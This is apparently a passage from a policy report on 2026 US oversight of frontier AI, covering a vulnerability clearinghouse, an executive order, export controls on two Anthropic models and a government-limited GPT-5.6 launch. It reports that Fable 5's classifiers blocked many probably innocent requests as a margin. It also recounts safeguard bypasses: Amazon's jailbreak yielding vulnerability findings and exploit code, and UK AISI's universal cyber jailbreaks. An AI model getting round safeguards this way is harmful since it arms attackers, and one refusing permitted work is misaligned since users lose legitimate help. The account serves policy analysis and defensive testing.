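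According to a senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, Gold Eagle first checks that participants are not duplicating work, then confirms that reported flaws are real. A team of government and industry engineers ranks and fixes them. At launch, administrators were still building a system to distribute the findings without leaking them. The official added that closed models such as Mythos would be used in the search for flaws.

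The reports go through a platform that CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws (GovCIO Media & Research, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). In August, CISA and the Treasury released a tool for the platform to spot duplicate reports and help with validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

It is less clear why the Treasury is in charge, since CISA and NIST usually do this kind of work. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the choice may reflect Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not specified who would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle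 coordinates repairs but cannot order companies to make them.

Its success depends on companies' willingness to report flaws, including ones that nobody can fix yet. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might hesitate because there was little detail about their legal protection. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could later subpoena the data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides some protection, but when the effort launched, that law was due to expire at the end of September 2026. The senior official told reporters that without renewal the effort was "fundamentally challenged". The Congressional Research Service says that a central store of flaws and model details would attract attackers.

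The White House promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. Even that would help a small utility, which can't investigate thousands of flaws by itself.

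### What section 3(c) disclaims

Clause 3(c) addresses fears of licensing by stating that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Preclearance here would mean requiring developers to get official approval before launching a model.

Section 3(c) prevents an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme. It does not forbid the agency from using other powers, and section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Section 5(c) also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue under section 3(c). NewsBusters'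 *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes a post that overstates the clause, in which David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI and crypto czar who was still advising the president, praised the order because it "expressly forbids" new licensing.

The clause also does not address informal pressure. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join, taking part may become the standard by which others judge companies, and those that stay out may suffer for it.

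### The signing that Trump called off

The administration had considered a much stronger measure, licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated the idea. The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected, and by May the draft order was voluntary.

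On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it could get in the way of America's lead over China.

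A senior White House official blamed Sacks. According to Cai and colleagues, Sacks had taken part in reviewing the order that week, and officials thought he supported it. On Wednesday night he began to worry that the voluntary review might one day become mandatory. He called Trump on Thursday morning without telling his staff, and argued that companies were already cooperating and that federal review would slow them down.

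Accounts of who else intervened conflict. Axios reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor listed both among those who persuaded the White House, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk replied that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Meta also said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump afterwards. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was also partly because several chief executives could not attend at such short notice.

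OpenAI supported the order. Other companies wanted to cut the government's access from 90 days to 14, and one person told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. Within the administration, Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

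Trump signed the revised order less than two weeks later, without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the leaked draft. The government's period of access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the list of officials to consult, where the draft had named only the NIST director. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers the shorter period the only substantive change. In the example above, the draft's full 90 days would have kept Heron from its partners until December 14.

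This casts doubt on some of the credit given to Sacks. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the shorter period, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models, and had pushed for the language against licensing. But the unsigned draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, was already voluntary, covered only advanced models and contained clause 3(c) word for word. Sacks may have won those points before the draft leaked. The cancellation itself gained little besides 60 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

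### The case for a voluntary design, and its gaps

The administration argues that America leads in AI because of private companies, so officials should work with them rather than direct them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this with the "top-down" approach of the Biden years. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House also said that overseeing every new model would chill free speech and innovation. A practical argument for a voluntary scheme is that officials can set it up in 60 days without waiting for Congress.

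In the same fact sheet, the administration says it is not "in the business of picking winners and losers". That is hard to reconcile with clause 3(b), under which officials help choose which companies receive the strongest models first. A bank outside the group would be slower to find its own flaws than a competitor inside it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, acknowledge this as a real drawback, along with the delay to participating developers. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting because the alternative is government access through informal channels, on terms that officials improvise for each model.

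Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a fiction that would let officials extend their control. Lennett (2026) quotes both in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. They could both be right, since a voluntary order may have no effect on a developer that refuses to take part but still give officials leverage over one that depends on the government.

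The Congressional Research Service describes three ways the review could miss dangerous models: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 made the third more likely. Developers also have a reason to decline, since those that take part may have to answer more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

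Another weakness is that the order provides no new funds, and section 5(b) makes all of it depend on what Congress has already appropriated. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse or for the security tools promised to states and local authorities. It also found it unclear what resources the classified benchmark would need and which organisations would do the technical work.

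## How export controls took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the US has used export controls against a particular frontier model.

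### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. The US government, UK AISI and private testers helped attack them before the release, and none found a universal jailbreak.

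People close to Anthropic said officials knew the launch was coming. One said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had notified the government several times and no one had objected. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release, in a story carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

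Trust was already low, however. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel over who could use the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but the company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Washington Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

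Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak. Its researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

It is unclear how deliberate this was. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy brought up the jailbreak during a call about something else, and that he told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also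 called officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. The officials had already checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and were not persuaded.

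Lutnick's letter arrived late that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

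### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal basis and evidence for the restrictions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

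On June 26 Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

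Fable 5 remained offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials were relying on knowing who the users were, because they could vet a hundred organisations but had to trust the filters for a public product.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on July 1.

### The legal mechanism

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main powers over exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. To apply these rules to an AI model, Commerce has to establish that the model is a controlled item, that someone is exporting it, and that this export needs a licence.

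The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Drawings for a jet engine are one example. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as technology. The letter also did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use.

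The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers sending items out of the country and also "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A "release" means letting the person inspect the technology or code in a way that reveals it, or passing it on in speech or writing. If an American company shows controlled drawings to a French engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to France. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so an Anthropic employee with a green card could have kept working on the models.

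Companies normally learn from published rules which exports need a licence. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop semiconductors and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

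Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the controls. One was a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule about military intelligence, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It allows BIS to send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Mayer Brown thinks that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives this concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the rule against every country. The controls cut off Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Anthropic also had little hope of getting licences, because BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

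The other ground was section 4817 of the statute, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. According to Justia's *Sec. 4817*, the power applies to technologies identified through a separate procedure that includes public notice and comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that procedure and, if not, why it thought it didn't have to.

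Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He was comparing "is informed" letters with ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. His testimony did not settle whether anyone had properly identified the two models as an emerging technology.

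### Weights, outputs and use of the running model

The case for the order depends on what Commerce was trying to control. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possible targets in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model.

Export law fits model weights best, because sending weights abroad is much like sending a design abroad. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary Fable 5 users. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including people needed to fix the jailbreak. Commerce also had no general control on weights to enforce. The Biden administration had created one in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months.

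**Dangerous outputs.** Text written by the model reaches the user, so it has clearly been released. If it contains information needed to build or use a controlled tool for cyberattacks, it may well count as technology. This theory comes closest to addressing the actual danger, but it doesn't match Lutnick's letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter required a licence for the models themselves and mentioned no particular outputs. Most answers from a general-purpose model also have nothing to do with weapons. The need to control the dangerous ones would justify requiring good filters. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

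In practice, the order stopped any use of the running model, which is where its legal basis is weakest. A customer in Paris who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but doesn't see the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website in June.

Commerce's best reply may be that enough access to a model could amount to taking its technology, because a developer can ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning,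 the essay argues, the chance that a rival might distil a model does not make ordinary use of it a release.

The House had already tried to fill this gap on January 12, 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control foreigners' use of American technology over a network, as well as its physical export. Its supporters were mostly concerned about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in the cloud because they can't buy them. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee.

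A court could reject Lawler's reading of the 2018 statute. Still, the House vote is awkward for Commerce, which used the power five months after the House voted overwhelmingly to grant it, without waiting for the Senate. Even the *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill the House passed, would require the Commerce Secretary to determine that the use of an item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, and to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations.

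Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5 and sued on June 23 to have the order thrown out. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

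### How serious was the jailbreak?

Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports the government's account, which Sacks posted on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted one, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then used export controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

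Anthropic considered it minor. On June 12 the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. It later gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In a separate comparison, all eight models that Anthropic named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

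If these results are right, the order did little to keep the abilities described in Amazon's report from foreign spies, because a Chinese model already had them.

Anthropic also explained why Fable 5 had tried to block such harmless work. Its classifiers, the filters around the model, stop requests that are clearly dangerous or ambiguous, as well as many that are probably innocent, to leave a safety margin. A jailbreak that unlocks only these probably innocent requests gives an attacker little of use, and Anthropic said Amazon's finding was of this kind. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, agreed that the government's response was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask.

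The comparison covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found. An official could reasonably ask whether the same technique would work on harder targets, where Fable 5's underlying model is far better than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. That conclusion comes from the company's own investigation, though it worked on the evidence with the government and Amazon. The government has published no tests that contradict it. Kessler told the House that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he said this was CAISI's job.

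Both accounts of the June 12 calls could be largely accurate. Amazon did get past a safeguard, and Amodei did decline to withdraw the model, but the two sides applied different standards. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that no one could bypass. Anthropic thought a bypass should matter only if it gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and warned that the stricter standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic has the better argument on standards, since no developer knows how to build a model that resists every jailbreak. But officials had a fair complaint about speed. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that they would never have acted if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the problem, had moved to fix it or paused access.

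### Did officials single out Anthropic?

There are good reasons to suspect that hostility toward Anthropic influenced the June order. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), although an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September. Sacks had been attacking Anthropic since at least October 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated after the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models.

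An administration official gave Axios a technical reason for the difference, saying that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set and that any that reached it would also have to go through the administration. CAISI's browser-attack tests partly support this, because Mythos Preview did far better than GPT-5.5. A jailbreak matters more when the model behind the filters is more dangerous, so it was reasonable to worry more about Fable 5 than about GPT-5.5. Two weeks after the order, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, but they did not impose a licence requirement.

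The NSA's earlier push for controls is harder to interpret. It suggests that security officials had worries separate from the Pentagon's quarrel, and that Amazon's jailbreak was partly an opportunity to get controls they already wanted.

The order was probably not simple retaliation. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to lift the controls after eighteen days, just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But officials' bad relationship with the company probably made them less willing to accept Amodei's assurances. Just Security observed that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat it was addressing and the steps that would remove it. The House members asked whether Commerce had measured every developer's models against the same standard, which outsiders can't check because the order came in a confidential letter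 to Anthropic.

### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the model may give information too vague to help an attacker in the remaining cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The 99% figure doesn't measure Fable 5's general resistance to jailbreaks.

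The fix, a new classifier, raises more false alarms during ordinary programming and debugging. These inconvenience users, including defenders trying to repair their own software.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a little embarrassing for the government, since the old safeguards were in place when Commerce acted. Commerce may still have been right, because strong safeguards can have a flaw. The only public account of CAISI's judgement is Anthropic's.

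Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded access before release, including to the safeguards. Its own technical staff will work alongside the testers.
- **Information.** It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify officials. It will also share new safeguards for testing, send the government its threat reports before publishing them, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
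- **Research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for official tests.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic did not specify a number of days or an amount of computing power in these promises, and it did not agree to wait for official approval before a launch. But the promises are less voluntary than they look. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick's June 30 letter cited the company's commitments, including working with the government on how to release future models, as his basis for lifting the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet those commitments.

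To avoid another argument over how much a jailbreak matters, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Helps with a narrow set of targets | Works for many kinds of attack |
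| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Widely known and available online |

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the scale for capability gain, because much weaker models could do the same things, and probably low for breadth. It might score higher on the other two criteria, since Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple. Anthropic's June proposal has no formula for combining the four scores. Officials who cared most about how easily someone could repeat the technique could still have reached a different conclusion from a company that cared most about what it achieved, but they would have been arguing about the same four criteria, with evidence for each.

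Anthropic wanted more than a voluntary scale. Even in its June 12 protest, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. When the models returned, it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

At the July hearing, Kessler told members he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, given that the June order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order.

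## How OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was limited to approved customers

Two weeks after Anthropic took its models offline, OpenAI agreed to a White House request to hold back GPT-5.6. The White House did not use any legal power. From June 26 to July 9, 2026, OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of customers whose names it had first sent to the government.

### The April objection on Mythos Preview

Officials had already made an informal request to Anthropic in April. The company wanted to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, which would have more than doubled the number of users. On April 29, an administration official confirmed that the White House had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

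One apparent worry was that attackers would get access to the model. Unauthorised users from a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, so even a short customer list didn't guarantee security. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the government also opposed giving more organisations access because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them without hurting the government's own use of the model.

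Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no threshold for deciding when to object. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the objection, but doing so would have worsened its relationship with the administration. The White House may have later dropped the objection, since officials approved a list of 111 organisations, close to the total Anthropic had wanted.

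A company cannot appeal a request like this, because no official has made a formal decision. The request also has no published text, so outsiders learn its terms from leaks and what the company chooses to disclose.

### From previews to a request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 of them.

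The request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices, ONCD and the science adviser's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

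Altman told his staff about the limited launch on Wednesday, June 24, and spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the same day. Senior officials already knew OpenAI's plan, but Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI was complying with two White House offices but could not be sure that it had satisfied the government, because no rule specified whose agreement was enough.

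In a memo on Thursday, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". On Friday OpenAI launched three versions of the model, all under the same restriction. Sol is the flagship, Terra is mid-priced, and Luna is the cheapest.

The arrangement looked much like the June order's procedure for trusted partners. But the order's classified test was not due until August, so no official could yet have designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model. OpenAI executives said at a launch-day briefing that the voluntary framework did not exist yet, WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

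### Who chose the customers

OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and got feedback, but its executives gave no details of how officials judged the names. The wording of Altman's memo implies that officials could reject a customer. OpenAI's public announcement was more guarded, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI notified the government. It is unclear whether officials ever rejected anyone, or which office made the final decision.

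OpenAI did not disclose the organisations' names or types, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Anthropic, by contrast, had named its launch partners for Project Glasswing. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that one way for OpenAI's partners to access GPT-5.6 was through Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers AI models from several companies.

The criteria for approving customers are unclear. Officials may have favoured operators of critical infrastructure, as the June order does. Foreign customers were apparently eligible, because OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week. It was expanding the preview globally by July 8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

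*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warned that without published criteria or an appeal process, officials could discriminate between companies. Customers face this risk as well as developers. A bank missing from the list could not tell whether an official had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it.

### How dangerous was GPT-5.6?

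OpenAI rates its models under its internal Preparedness Framework. A model rates "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. It rates "Critical" if it can, without human help, build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On launch day, OpenAI rated all three versions of GPT-5.6 High and none Critical. The High rating alone can't explain the request, since GPT-5.5 was also rated High.

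*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, reported that Sol found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and built components of attacks, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. It also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of browser attacks, while using about a third as many output tokens. GPT-5.5 had been well behind Mythos Preview on the same test. The ExploitBench result supports the official description of GPT-5.6 as "Mythos-like", at least for this skill.

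OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, has results from two outside testers, UK AISI and the security company Irregular:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: expert hacking puzzles | 85.0% ± 11.6 | 95.0% ± 9.8 |
| UK AISI: The Last Ones, a simulated company network, completed | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| UK AISI: Doing Life, a network with more protections, reached step 21 of 23 | 1 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
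| Irregular: unknown flaws in current products, challenges solved | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, average success | about 25% | 28% |

These samples are small, and none of the five gaps would be convincing alone, but Sol is ahead in every row. Irregular judged it equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, and noted that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the unknown flaws. UK AISI saw a clearer improvement and concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if given access and told to do so.

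The models' capabilities gave officials a moderate case for extra caution with Sol but a poor one for holding back Luna. Luna did worse on OpenAI's own hacking puzzles than GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Officials may have treated the three versions as one model, or OpenAI may have preferred to launch them together.

Their case on safeguards was much stronger. UK AISI attacked the safeguards in several rounds while OpenAI made repairs. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full hacking ability. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had help that a criminal would not get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live readings from the filters.

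OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks gave more reassuring results. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a common AI chip. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline over one disputed bypass, yet GPT-5.6 went on general sale despite the series of universal jailbreaks UK AISI found. Officials may have thought GPT-5.6 less dangerous, accepted by July that no developer can block every jailbreak, or simply trusted OpenAI more. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell why the two models were treated differently.

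Later events gave the cautious side some support. In August, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant for security work, to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. An attacker could combine them to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a website's code and the rest of the computer. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that Google fixed the problem. The discovery suggests that skilled people could get further with the technology than the browser tests implied, though it does not contradict OpenAI's June rating, which concerned attacks without human help.

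### The release, and the dispute over approval

During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman told CNBC (2026) on the day of the general release that when government testers reported a problem, OpenAI either fixed it or argued that the behaviour was desirable. He said the company had made "many changes", but he did not name any. He also called the government's technical ability impressive.

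On July 7, a source said the administration had given OpenAI approval, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. OpenAI also said it had received approval, according to Smillie (2026), *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* A White House official denied this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

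The official's denial was legally correct, since no one had ordered OpenAI to wait, but it is hard to believe as an account of what happened. It doesn't fit Altman's memo or Lutnick's warning, and it doesn't explain why a company that wanted a broad release would limit itself to about 20 customers. The denial also spares officials some responsibility if a criminal uses GPT-5.6 in a serious attack, because they can say they never approved it.

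OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

### Why OpenAI complied

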